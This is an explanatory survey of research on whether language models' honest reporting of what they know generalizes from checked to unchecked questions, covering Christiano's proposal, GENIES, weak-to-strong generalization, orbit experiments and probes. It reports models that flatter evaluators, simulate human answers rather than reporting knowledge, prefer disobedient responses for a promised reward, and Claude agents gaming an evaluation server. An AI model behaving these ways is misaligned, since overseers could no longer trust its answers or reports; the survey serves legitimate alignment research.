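Arguments about simplicity and reuse don't settle which reporter ordinary training will produce, so Christiano proposed an experiment. Because nobody can grade answers to questions that are beyond everyone, researchers can instead pick a kind of question that some people can answer, keep those people's answers out of the training data, and have them grade the model's answers at the end. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, the graders are bilingual speakers, who can judge the tone of a French sentence but whose judgements of tone aren't used in training.

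### The protocol

With French as the example, the experiment goes like this:

1. Choose three to five kinds of question about something the model already predicts well, such as grammar, definitions and tone.
2. Confirm that the model uses each kind of knowledge when it predicts text.
3. Fine-tune the model on correct answers to every kind of question except one, here tone.
4. Ask it about tone, and have the bilingual speakers grade the answers.
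5. Fine-tune a second copy of the model with tone included, and grade it on the same tone questions.

Some kinds of question are harder than others, so the test includes a second copy of the model that did train on the kind left out of the first copy's training. Suppose the first copy gets 90% of grammar questions right and 70% of tone questions (these numbers are invented). If the copy that trained on tone gets only 72% of tone questions right, then most of the drop is because tone questions are harder, and leaving them out of training lowered the score by two points. Christiano therefore advised fixing one category for the evaluation and comparing models that did and didn't train on it. He also wanted researchers to look at the kinds of mistake the model makes, since two models with the same score can fail in very different ways.

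### Choosing the categories

Besides grammar, definitions and tone, Christiano listed three other ways to divide up the questions.

| Split by | Train on | Test on |
|---|---|---|
| Language pair | German and Spanish | French |
| Reading level | First-grade to eighth-grade sentences | College-level sentences |
| Subject and style | Fiction and news | Informal conversation |

A model trained on German and tested on French has to do the same task in a new language, while one trained on grammar and tested on tone has to do a new task on familiar material. The reading-level split is probably closest to the eventual use, in which questions get harder until no person can answer them. Christiano didn't know which split to start with, and thought that if the results differed, it would be valuable to find out why.

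All of these splits use only a few categories because the real problem involves only a few jumps. With a thousand categories, almost any category left out would closely resemble something in the training data, so success would be weak evidence that a model can make a large jump. Christiano was still interested in how the results change as the number of categories grows, and in whether variety within each category can make up for having few categories. For example, training on many different kinds of question about eighth-grade sentences might help a model answer questions about college-level ones.

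Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran a large experiment of this type in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They built 69 pairs of datasets, fine-tuned models on the first dataset in each pair, and tested them on the second. In some pairs the skill changes, such as from programming to US history, and in others the difficulty, language or setting changes. The models were reward models, which pick the better of two responses instead of writing their own. Their choices are easy to grade, but the results may not hold for models that write answers.

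### Measuring how much carries over

A convenient measure is the recovered gap:

recovered gap = (held-out score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

All three scores are on the held-out kind of question. The baseline is the model's score before fine-tuning, the held-out score comes from the copy not trained on that kind, and the ceiling comes from the copy that was. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the baseline is 55%, the held-out score is 70% and the ceiling is 85%. The recovered gap is 15/30, or 50%, which means that fine-tuning on grammar and definitions improved the score on tone half as much as training on tone did.

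Because the formula divides by a difference, it magnifies small errors. With 500 graded questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about four points. The share of the gap recovered could therefore be from 37% to 63%, before counting error in the baseline or the ceiling.

Clymer and colleagues defined "elicitation" as *S*/*T* and "differential elicitation" as (*S* − *Z*)/*T*, where *S* is accuracy after fine-tuning on other data, *Z* is accuracy without fine-tuning and *T* is the ceiling. The invented scores above give 82% for elicitation and 18% for differential elicitation. The first figure makes the result look better than it is, because coin flips on yes-or-no questions would score 50/85, or 59%. The second makes it look worse than it is, because a perfect result here would score only 35%.

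The difference matters when reading their results. On the 15 pairs they selected as a benchmark, ordinary fine-tuning had an average differential elicitation of 4%, where matching the ceiling would have given about 48%. That is roughly a twelfth of the gap. (They chose those pairs partly because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them, so the figure isn't typical of all 69.)

The ceiling can be too high. Training on tone may teach the model new things about tone as well as getting it to report what it already knew, as one commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out. Clymer and colleagues found signs that fine-tuning creates new mechanisms in the model for some simple algorithmic tasks, so they limited training to at most 650 examples when measuring the ceiling. They also found that a model could raise the ceiling by exploiting quirks of the test data. In their datasets on sycophancy, the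 tendency to tell users what they want to hear, particular prompts always went with particular answers, so they measured the ceiling on cleaned versions instead.

The upper limit can also be too low. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined experiments in which a weaker model supplies the training answers for a stronger one. Researchers usually set the upper limit at the stronger model's score after training on correct answers, but the weaker model knows some things that the stronger one doesn't, and making full use of both would give a significantly higher score. So a model that recovers 100% of the gap does as well as it would with one particular form of direct training, but it may still not report everything it knows.

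### Missing knowledge and missing reports

Christiano designed the test to separate failures of ability from failures of motive. He used "motive" to mean, roughly, the rule the model follows when it answers, such as "report what you know" or "say what people want to hear". Comparing three measurements helps to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

| Predictions that depend on tone | Copy trained on tone | Copy not trained on tone | Likely explanation |
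|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The model doesn't know about tone |
| Poor | Accurate | Inaccurate | Fine-tuning taught it about tone |
| Good | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | It uses tone, but this fine-tuning can't make it report tone |
| Good | Accurate | Inaccurate | Reporting didn't carry over |
| Good | Accurate | Accurate | Reporting carried over |

The first column requires showing that the model uses tone. A low average loss on French text isn't enough, since a model can predict most words without using tone. A better check is to take pairs of letters about the same events, one angry and one sad, and swap their endings. If the model consistently gives the real endings a higher probability than the swapped ones, its predictions depend on tone or on something that goes with it, such as exclamation marks. The letters in each pair should therefore match in punctuation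 too. Changing the model's internal representation, as in Anthropic's experiment with Texas and California, gives stronger evidence.

If the measurements show that reporting didn't carry over, the model may just not have learned what a question about tone means, so the result doesn't show that it has learned to please its evaluators. Christiano expected ordinary failures like this in models of GPT-3's generation, but not the instrumental policy.

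The model's wrong answers can help distinguish these explanations. For example, the French remark "Bravo, c'est du propre !" is literally praise for something clean, but speakers use it sarcastically about a mess or a disgrace. Someone working from a dictionary would conclude that the speaker is pleased. If the model's mistakes were concentrated on sentences like this, and matched the answers of English speakers with dictionaries, that would suggest it was simulating such a reader. Mistakes scattered across all kinds of sentence would suggest confusion.

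### What can spoil the result

#### Learning only the format

Before fine-tuning, a language model may answer a question with another question, or with a paragraph when the answer should be one word. Training on questions about grammar can correct the format of its answers, which will raise its score on questions about tone, the kind left out of training, even if the model has learned nothing about reporting what it knows.

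Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used a baseline prompt containing example questions with randomly assigned labels, which shows the model what an answer looks like without revealing which answers are right. If such a prompt raised the baseline in the invented example from 55% to 65%, the recovered gap would fall from 50% to 25%, because two-thirds of the apparent transfer would have come from learning the answer format.

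#### Differences in difficulty

Comparing two copies of the model on the same questions corrects for how hard a category is, but it doesn't separate the effect of a new kind of question from that of harder questions. If the tone questions are harder than the rest, a poor result may come from the increase in difficulty.

Researchers could match the categories for difficulty, but people may misjudge which questions are hard for a model. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) instead ranked questions from the results of thousands of language models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a question's difficulty from who gets it right. They found that training at one level of difficulty often gives limited gains at others, so without matching, researchers could easily mistake the effect of a change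 in difficulty for a failure to report.

#### Answers in the pretraining text

Christiano's main doubt about the translation experiment was that a model could imitate honest discussions of French in its pretraining text. Clymer and colleagues' results suggest that familiarity with text has a large effect on how fine-tuned models respond. They compared their fine-tuned models with a rule that picks the response to which the original model, without fine-tuning, assigns the higher probability as text. Across the 69 pairs, the fine-tuned models tended to do well where this rule did well, with a correlation of 0.7, while the correlation with the ceiling was below 0.07. LLaMA-30B, the fine-tuned model they studied most closely, agreed with the rule on more test examples (70%) than it answered correctly (66%).

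Accuracy on a kind of question left out of training can make transfer look better than it is. In experiments by Clymer and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on programming problems reached 84% accuracy on US history questions. But models that transferred well in this way often failed on examples designed to expose other habits. In one set, the instructions forbade something while mentioning that the responder would receive $100 for doing it, and the models often preferred the disobedient response. The researchers suspected that fine-tuning more easily picks up features common in pretraining text, though they had only weak evidence for this.

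Image researchers have run into a similar problem, since they often train a classifier on some types of picture and test it on a type they left out. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) found that a pretrained network may already contain information about the left-out type, so a method can score well without being good at generalizing. One warning sign is when training only the last layer works better than training the whole network.

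Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can draw out knowledge a model hasn't seen people state. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained an image model on labels from AlexNet, a much weaker image classifier from 2012. The stronger model had seen no classification labels in pretraining, yet it became significantly more accurate than AlexNet. This result makes it harder to explain every success by imitation, but it is only one proof of concept, and classifying images is very different from answering open questions about them.

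### Testing on a game

Christiano's remedy was to test a model on a game it has never read about. He described a version with StarCraft and a more detailed one with the board game Go. In the Go version, the model would learn to play the game and to answer questions in English. Researchers would then choose several kinds of question about the game, such as whether a group of stones is alive or dead, what the opponent will do next, or which stone breaks a ladder. (A ladder is a chase across the board that ends in capture unless a stone in its path lets the fleeing stones escape.) They would fine-tune the model on all but one kind and test it on the kind left out. They could also test transfer to more complex positions or to other games. For the test to work as intended, they would have to remove writing about Go from the English text.

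A game also makes it easier to check what information the model uses. In Go, researchers can remove the stone that breaks a ladder and see whether the model now starts the chase. If it reliably starts the chase without the stone but not with it, its moves depend on that stone, whatever it answers when asked.

One commenter doubted that the English and Go halves of such a model would connect well enough. If they connect only at a high level, the English half may have no access to parts of the Go half that earlier questions didn't require, and the model would then fail on a new kind of question that needs them. The commenter noted that a person given a Go problem in words can picture the board and then study the picture, but a network that processes everything in a single pass can't. Christiano suggested having the Go network produce a 19-by-19 grid of internal descriptions, one for each point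 on the board, which the language network could use while answering. He hoped researchers could adjust the design until the model answered some kinds of question, then test whether it could answer others.

The comment thread also includes a simpler test that uses no human text. A model learns to give the length of the shortest path from *s* to *t* in networks of up to *N* points. Researchers then fine-tune it to give the distance from *s* to some point *u* along that path, but only on much smaller networks. If it can also do this on large networks, it has learned to report an intermediate distance where nobody trained it to. The test assumes that the model works out the distance to *u* while computing the distance to *t*. Researchers would have to confirm this, since the model might find the total some other way.

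### Questions that no human can answer

Removing the text still leaves some differences between the experiment and the real problem. When bilingual speakers grade the tone questions, a model can pass by predicting what a bilingual speaker would say. It would be a human simulator of a well-informed person, and the test couldn't distinguish it from a direct translator. Clymer and colleagues acknowledged the same limit in their work, where a model could do well on every task by imitating human judgement.

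They suggested moving to narrow tasks at which language models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word. Researchers could also ask about Go positions that human experts misjudge, and use a stronger Go program to work out the right answers. A model that imitated experts would get those questions wrong. Christiano's own suggestions were more modest, such as harder reading levels or technical passages that most bilingual people can't translate.

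Test questions also tend to contain fewer distractions than real ones. Canavan and colleagues gave models pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a line saying that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most of the methods they tested by more than ten percentage points. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods used prompts and small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, so the results don't carry over directly to fine-tuning. But they show that a test without such distractions can give too favourable a result.

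Some real questions also have no answer the model could know. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements and found that the methods were about as confident on the judgements as on the maths. A held-out test in which every question has a known answer wouldn't reveal this. In real use nobody would have the correct answers to compare against, so the failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

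### Forecasts and objections

Christiano expected that training on two categories of questions would not by itself transfer to a third, so his 50% chance of a strong positive result presumably allows for additional training that rewards plausible answers. He thought either outcome would be informative. If models reported accurately on held-out questions, the instrumental policy would become the main remaining reason for pessimism. If they didn't, researchers would have more ordinary problems to study. He also expected some optimists to change their minds if models learned to bluff convincingly without becoming honest.

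The commenter who put the chance of a negative result above 80% still thought the model might well score far above zero on the held-out questions and impress many people. The commenter also expected it to give more answers that look right but are wrong than a directly trained model would. The commenter counted that outcome as negative because relying on such a model for important decisions would be irresponsible. Christiano's standard was also high. He wanted a method that would keep working however capable models become, and he wanted its answers to reflect everything the system knows.

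Another commenter worried that the result would be hard to interpret, because each cell in Christiano's grid is a number between 0 and 1 rather than a tick. For example, a model trained on correct answers about tone might give coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, while one trained only to be coherent about tone does so 17% of the time. Christiano said he would tentatively call that a negative result, but that the trend matters more than any single figure, especially whether the difference shrinks as models improve.

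The same discussion raised the possibility that model size would matter more than the training method, so that a model ten times larger would do better even with a cruder objective. Christiano accepted that size could have the bigger effect, but hoped at least to find settings where transfer approaches the performance of direct training as models grow. He was less sympathetic to optimists who might dismiss a failure because future models will be smarter, since the test uses only subjects in which the model is already competent. Clymer and colleagues later found that larger models transferred better between ordinary datasets, but on average no better on the examples designed to expose bad habits. Small models did give some idea of how larger ones would behave, as the accuracies of the 7-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.90 across the 69 pairs.

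The reader with the 80% forecast also questioned how much depends on the result. In scalable oversight, AI assistants help people check more questions, for example by breaking a hard one into parts or setting out the arguments on each side. If that works, developers might not have to rely on a model's answers carrying over to questions they can't check. Christiano agreed that a negative result would count against hopes for generalization but not against scalable oversight. He thought the two could work together, with people using the facts a model reports reliably to help check its other answers. He also thought reports were a better candidate for generalization than decisions, because translating a model's picture of the world into words is a single uniform task, unlike making good decisions.

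## Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Most of the evidence on whether accuracy carries over to questions people can't check comes from experiments that split questions by difficulty. Researchers train a model on easy questions, or on answers from a less capable labeller, and then test it on harder ones. This resembles the intended use, in which people check the answers they can and rely on the model for the rest. The best-known results are from 2023 and 2024, on models that are now several generations old, so later replications and failures matter as much as the original findings.

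### From third-grade science to college physics

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) reported the most encouraging result in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. Their main model was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model, before any training as an assistant. They tested it on four public sets of questions: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, trivia that takes several steps of reasoning, and arithmetic word problems. They classed questions as easy or hard using human measures such as school grade, expert rating or number of reasoning steps.

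In the main experiments, the researchers "trained" the model only by putting eight or ten solved questions into the prompt, leaving its parameters unchanged. On hard test questions, easy examples usually recovered 70–100% of the gap between the model's performance with no solved questions and its performance with hard ones. For school science and for the high-school and college questions, easy examples worked as well as hard ones. Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters on 160 questions gave similar results, except on the word problems, where easy training did worse.

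Ten school questions can't teach a model college physics, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. Hase and colleagues suggested that easy examples encourage a model to give true answers, and that this effect holds at any level of difficulty. They also tested whether the examples merely taught the answer format. When they tried trivially simple questions in the same format, scores still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format wasn't the whole explanation.

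The effect weakened as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. Third-grade science still helped a lot, but the decline matters because the difference in difficulty may be much larger between the questions people can check and the ones they most want to ask.

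In 2025, Kordi and colleagues found far less transfer. They split each of six benchmarks into ten equal bins by difficulty, which they scored based on which questions models get wrong. They then fine-tuned seven Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Gains were largest in neighbouring bins and smaller in more distant ones, and some scores fell below the model's score before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, training on the easiest bin helped with other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half.

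The disagreement comes partly from different meanings of "hard." Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty are poor predictors of which questions are difficult for models. In one set of mathematics problems, for example, the correlation between difficulty for models and the number of reasoning steps was −0.08. Many of the questions that Hase and colleagues called hard may therefore have been easy for the model. This weakens their result as evidence about difficulty in general, but it matters less for elicitation, where the hope is that models know things people find hard. Questions that most models get wrong are a poor test of reporting, because the model may not know the answer.

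The starting models also differed. Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, so more fine-tuning may have had little left to bring out. They measured gains over the starting score, not the share of a gap recovered. A gain near zero, as on school science, could therefore mean that the model was already reporting what it knew. But this doesn't explain why narrow training lowered some scores.

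### Teaching a fact or uncovering it

If training on easy questions works by uncovering knowledge, it should help only with questions whose answers the model already has in some form. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested this with identifiers from the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of terms used to describe genes and their products. Each term has its own identifier, such as GO:0005634 for "nucleus", and learning 400 of them gives a model very little help in working out another.

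The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 400 terms and tested it on 400 others after each of 20 passes through the training data. The model already had 21 of the unseen terms right, which left 379. It went on to give the correct identifier for 22 of those, or 5.8%.

Almost all of the 22 successes were on terms the model could already get right some of the time. Before fine-tuning, the researchers had sampled 50 answers for each term, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. About 40 of the unseen terms had at least one correct answer among the 50, and success on the other 338 was negligible. So fine-tuning uncovered some facts, but only about half of those the model sometimes got right before fine-tuning.

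Fine-tuning could also teach the model facts, but only those in the training data. In a parallel experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 800 terms from a catalogue of human symptoms and traits. Its accuracy on those terms rose from 2.8% to 71.9%. It learned about 70% of the terms for which it had never produced the right identifier. These took an average of 11 passes through the training data, compared with three for the terms it partly knew.

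The 5.8% doesn't predict results in other subjects, because arbitrary identifiers mostly lack the patterns that carry over from one case to the next in questions about physics or the tone of a letter. The figure may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted a success if the model gave the right answer after any of the 20 passes, even if it later got it wrong. Of the 43 Gene Ontology identifiers the model knew at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during training, and it was much more likely to do so for terms left out of training. Fine-tuning a model to report some facts can therefore make it worse at reporting others that nobody is checking.

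### Solving problems and judging solutions

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) had models write full solutions to competition problems from the MATH benchmark, which are graded from level 1 to level 5. They gave the models solutions for levels 1–3 and only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The models were 7-billion- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open model for mathematics. They tested the models on 500 problems from all five levels.

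With the better of two training sets, the larger model solved 32.2% of the test problems after training on easy levels and 35.4% after training on all levels. With solved easy problems in the prompt and no fine-tuning, it solved 19.8%. If 19.8% is the baseline, training on easy levels produced 79% of the improvement that training on all levels did, similar to the results of Hase and colleagues.

However, about half of those test problems were easy. The clearest comparison on hard problems alone comes from the smaller model, which solved 14.9% of them after training on easy problems and 13.7% after training on problems of all levels. The difference is about three problems, which is too small to show that either kind of training worked better. Both scores are low, and the model may have lacked the ability to solve most of the hard problems.

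Sun and colleagues' main idea was that the ability to judge solutions may carry over from easy problems to hard ones better than the ability to write them. They trained a second model to judge the steps and final answers of solutions to easy problems, then used it to judge solutions at every level of difficulty. The first model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers weighted each solution's vote on the final answer by the judge's score. This beat a plain majority vote, by a wider margin on harder problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the larger model reached 52.5% on the whole test, compared with 46.0% for a plain vote over 256 solutions.

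This is relevant to reporting because judging a solution is closer to answering "is this true?" than writing one is. But using the judge to train the smaller model further helped mostly on easy problems, where its score rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems, its score rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, again a gain of about three problems. Its overall score rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the previous best of 33.0% for a model trained on all levels.

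Kordi and colleagues later reported results that cast doubt on whether learning to solve easy questions helps a model solve hard ones. They didn't test judges, so Sun and colleagues' more interesting claim, which is about judges, is still open.

### Labels from a weaker model

People may give wrong answers to questions just beyond their ability instead of leaving them unanswered. In 2023, OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studied this problem by using a small model in place of the person. The researchers fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

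The baseline was the small model's score, and the ceiling was the larger model's score after training on correct answers. The results varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or what follows from a sentence | Often about half; about 25% with the largest difference in size | A "confidence loss", which raised the 25% to nearly 80% |
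| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% for some closer pairs | Training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text without labels, though most of the gap remained |

The confidence loss lets the larger model disagree with its labels. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the model towards the weak label, and the extra term pulls it towards its own current answer, rounded to a firm yes or no. The combined target is:

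target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the model's own rounded answer

Suppose the weak label is "yes" (1), the larger model leans towards "no" (0), and α is 0.75. The target is then 0.25, so the larger model can keep answering "no". If α were zero, the target would be 1, and training would push the model towards "yes". The method relies on the larger model being right when the two disagree. It hurt performance on some tasks, particularly when the models were similar in size.

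The experiments also measured how much the larger model copied the smaller one's mistakes. After ordinary fine-tuning, the two models agreed more often than the smaller one was right, so the larger model must have copied some errors. On the language tasks, the larger model's accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have increased the recovered gap by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires the correct answers. Larger models copied fewer errors, despite having more capacity to learn them. The confidence loss reduced the copying further.

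These percentages could look worse with a different baseline. Hase and colleagues pointed out that a strong model with no fine-tuning can greatly outperform a fine-tuned weak one. Suppose the weak model scores 60%, the strong model scores 75% before fine-tuning and 80% after it, and the ceiling is 90%. Fine-tuning then recovers 67% of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling, but 33% of the gap between the strong model's original score and the ceiling. The OpenAI researchers also found that, on many language tasks, their largest models did about as well with five solved examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning, which suggests that this knowledge was easy to bring out.

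*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzes the copying problem theoretically. It derives limits on how well the strong model can do, which depend mainly on the weak model's quality and the training objective. In practice, this means training should stop before the strong model fits the weak model's labels too closely.

Later work made much more progress on the preference task, where the original methods did worst. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an experiment on chat preferences in which a Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, about 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%.

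That doesn't mean weak supervision is solved. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gain vanished in production. The agents could also submit attempts to an evaluation server, and computing a recovered gap requires correct answers, so they were searching for a method that scored well on questions whose answers somebody already had. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) adds that the experiment showed the agents could game their reward. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck is now designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting.

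### Changes other than difficulty

Real questions can differ from the training questions in subject, length and purpose as well as difficulty. The GENIES testbed covers many such changes, and the results for ordinary fine-tuning vary widely around their average of 4%. Clymer and colleagues measured each pair of training and test sets by differential elicitation, the change in accuracy after fine-tuning divided by the ceiling. Training on easy instructions gave +0.18 on hard ones, but training on easy programming problems gave −0.06 on hard ones, slightly worse than no fine-tuning.

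The most surprising result came from training on short responses and testing on long ones, where fine-tuning scored 0.00 and a random baseline scored 0.52. Random choices are right about half the time, so the original model must have been picking the wrong response almost every time, and fine-tuning did not correct this. Clymer and colleagues also tried several methods that use the model's internal activity, and none consistently beat the others across the benchmark.

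*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) combines this kind of test with weak supervision. It trains a strong reward model on preference labels from a weaker one, then examines whether an improvement in the original domain holds when the preferences come from a different source. Canavan and colleagues' 2026 stress tests, which add distractions to hard questions, give another reason to expect lower scores in practice.

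### Predicting orbits without using forces

All the models discussed so far learned from text in which people often state the facts that researchers later ask about. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) removed this help by training a model with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the next positions almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² > 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to output the force of gravity on each planet.

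This is close to the elicitation proposal. The force corresponds to the fact people want reported, and a model would seem to need Newton's law to predict orbits so well. The researchers supplied the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and the model's answers for the other points were poor.

In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then searched for formulas that matched its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One formula made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a single mass. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in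 all five samples, so the training data contained enough information to find the law.

Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model represents the concept people want it to report. Christiano's grid gives tone a tick in its top row because predicting French text well seems to require knowing the tone. The same reasoning can fail for orbits. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' paths from the shapes of their orbits decades before Newton explained them with forces, and a model can likewise predict orbits without representing forces.

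Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that this happens in a simplified version of the task. They first fixed a separate problem with how the original model represented positions, then varied how many past positions the model was given. With 100, the model's internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999).

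The reason is that two positions aren't enough to draw an ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's method. If **r**(*t*) is the planet's position and Δ*t* is a short time step, then approximately:

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) = 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(Δ*t*)²

Here **a** is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model that sees only the last two positions has to work out **a** to predict the next one, while a model that sees the whole path can continue the curve instead. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the models that saw more positions predicted better, so choosing the model with the best predictions would have meant choosing one that represented force less precisely.

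Fine-tuning can also damage a concept the model already has. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) compares fine-tuning with a probe, a small separate model that reads the internal activity of an unchanged network. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned model's predicted forces had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true ones, so it was predicting repulsion where there should be attraction. On planets where fine-tuning failed in this way, the probe's correlation was above 0.85. The probe did poorly on Venus, with a correlation of only about 0.4, but its success on the other planets means that a wrong answer after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model never had the knowledge.

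Vafa and colleagues saw a different kind of failure in three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the 450 points of a planet's path and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked it to fill in the rest without telling it that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The models had been trained on a great deal of text about physics, so they had probably learned Newton's law but failed to recognise that the question called for it.

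The same researchers' tests on Othello, a board game, show that predictive training can still help. They trained a model to predict moves, then fine-tuned it to say which player had more pieces on the board. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an identical network without the predictive training. But models fine-tuned to reproduce the whole board often got squares wrong while still getting the set of legal next moves right. They seemed to keep the details that mattered for predicting moves and lose others. Even an honest reporter would give inaccurate answers about the lost details.

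### Hard questions that people can answer

Researchers need the right answers to score these tests, and people supplied those answers for most of the questions. Hase and colleagues acknowledged that their findings might not extend to problems that almost no amount of human effort can reliably answer, such as unsolved scientific questions.

A human simulator could therefore pass many of the tests, just as it could pass the translation test by imitating a bilingual speaker. If a model trained on third-grade questions does well on college physics, it isn't answering like someone who knows only third-grade science. But a physics lecturer would also have answered the third-grade questions correctly, so the training fits a simulator of the lecturer as well as it fits a direct translator.

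The test on ChatGPT preferences can't distinguish a model that reports what it knows from one that simulates human answers, because the correct label is itself a human judgement and a perfect human simulator would score 100%. GENIES also includes a slightly more informative pair that tests models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. Fine-tuning gave a differential elicitation of +0.25 on this pair. This is some evidence against a simulator of the average person, but a simulator of a well-informed person would know about the misconceptions too.

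Larger models copy fewer of a small model's errors. This is more direct evidence, but the OpenAI researchers warned against relying on it. Their strong models may never have learned to predict a small language model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting people. Human-level answers also appeared throughout their models' pretraining text, which may have made such answers unusually easy to elicit.

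The orbit experiment avoids this problem because an equation gives the correct forces and the model had no human text to imitate. Fine-tuning on correct answers failed most clearly in this experiment.

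## Whether a model's activations hold more than its answers say

On most of the planets where fine-tuning produced the wrong forces, a probe recovered roughly the right ones from the same network before fine-tuning. A probe reads a model's activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, and is often a linear classifier. Probes are therefore another possible way to extract knowledge that a model uses but that doesn't appear in its answers. Several papers from 2026 measured how much probes reveal beyond the model's answers, and their results range from a great deal to almost nothing.

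### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want a probe that separates true statements from false ones.

1. They collect statements whose truth they know, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France".
2. They run the unchanged model on each statement and record its activations at one layer and one position, often the last word. This gives a list of numbers **h** for each statement, usually thousands of numbers long.
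3. They find weights **w** and a constant *b* that give true statements high scores and false ones low scores.
4. They test the probe on statements that they left out of step 3.

The usual formula is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability *p* that the statement is true:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + *b*))

The product **w** · **h** is the sum of each activation times its weight. If the activations are 1.5 and 0.5, the weights are 2 and −1, and *b* = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and *p* is about 0.82. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far each statement's activations lie along it. A simpler way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

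Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two true statements score 5.1 and 4.8, and two false ones score 4.9 and 4.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. But a rule that answers "true" to every score above zero would accept all four and be right only half the time, so a system can rank answers well and still answer no better than chance.

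Probes find information that models use badly. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, noticed that language models make mistakes on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. In several small open models, a single linear projection of the activations recovered the size of numbers in both notations to within about 2.3%. That error is too large to answer this question reliably, since 570 and 580 differ by less than 2%, but it is small enough for most comparisons.

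### What a successful probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the answer, but not that the model uses this information. Activations also reflect a question's length, topic and wording, and a probe may rely on any of these if they correlate with the correct label.

Researchers can test whether the model uses the probe's direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of that direction to **h** while the model is running. If the model uses it, the model's answers should change.

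*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) tried this with 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 variants that lacked essential information or contradicted themselves. One variant asks how many license plates have two different letters but also requires the two letters to be the same, and Llama-3.1-8B answered it with a number.

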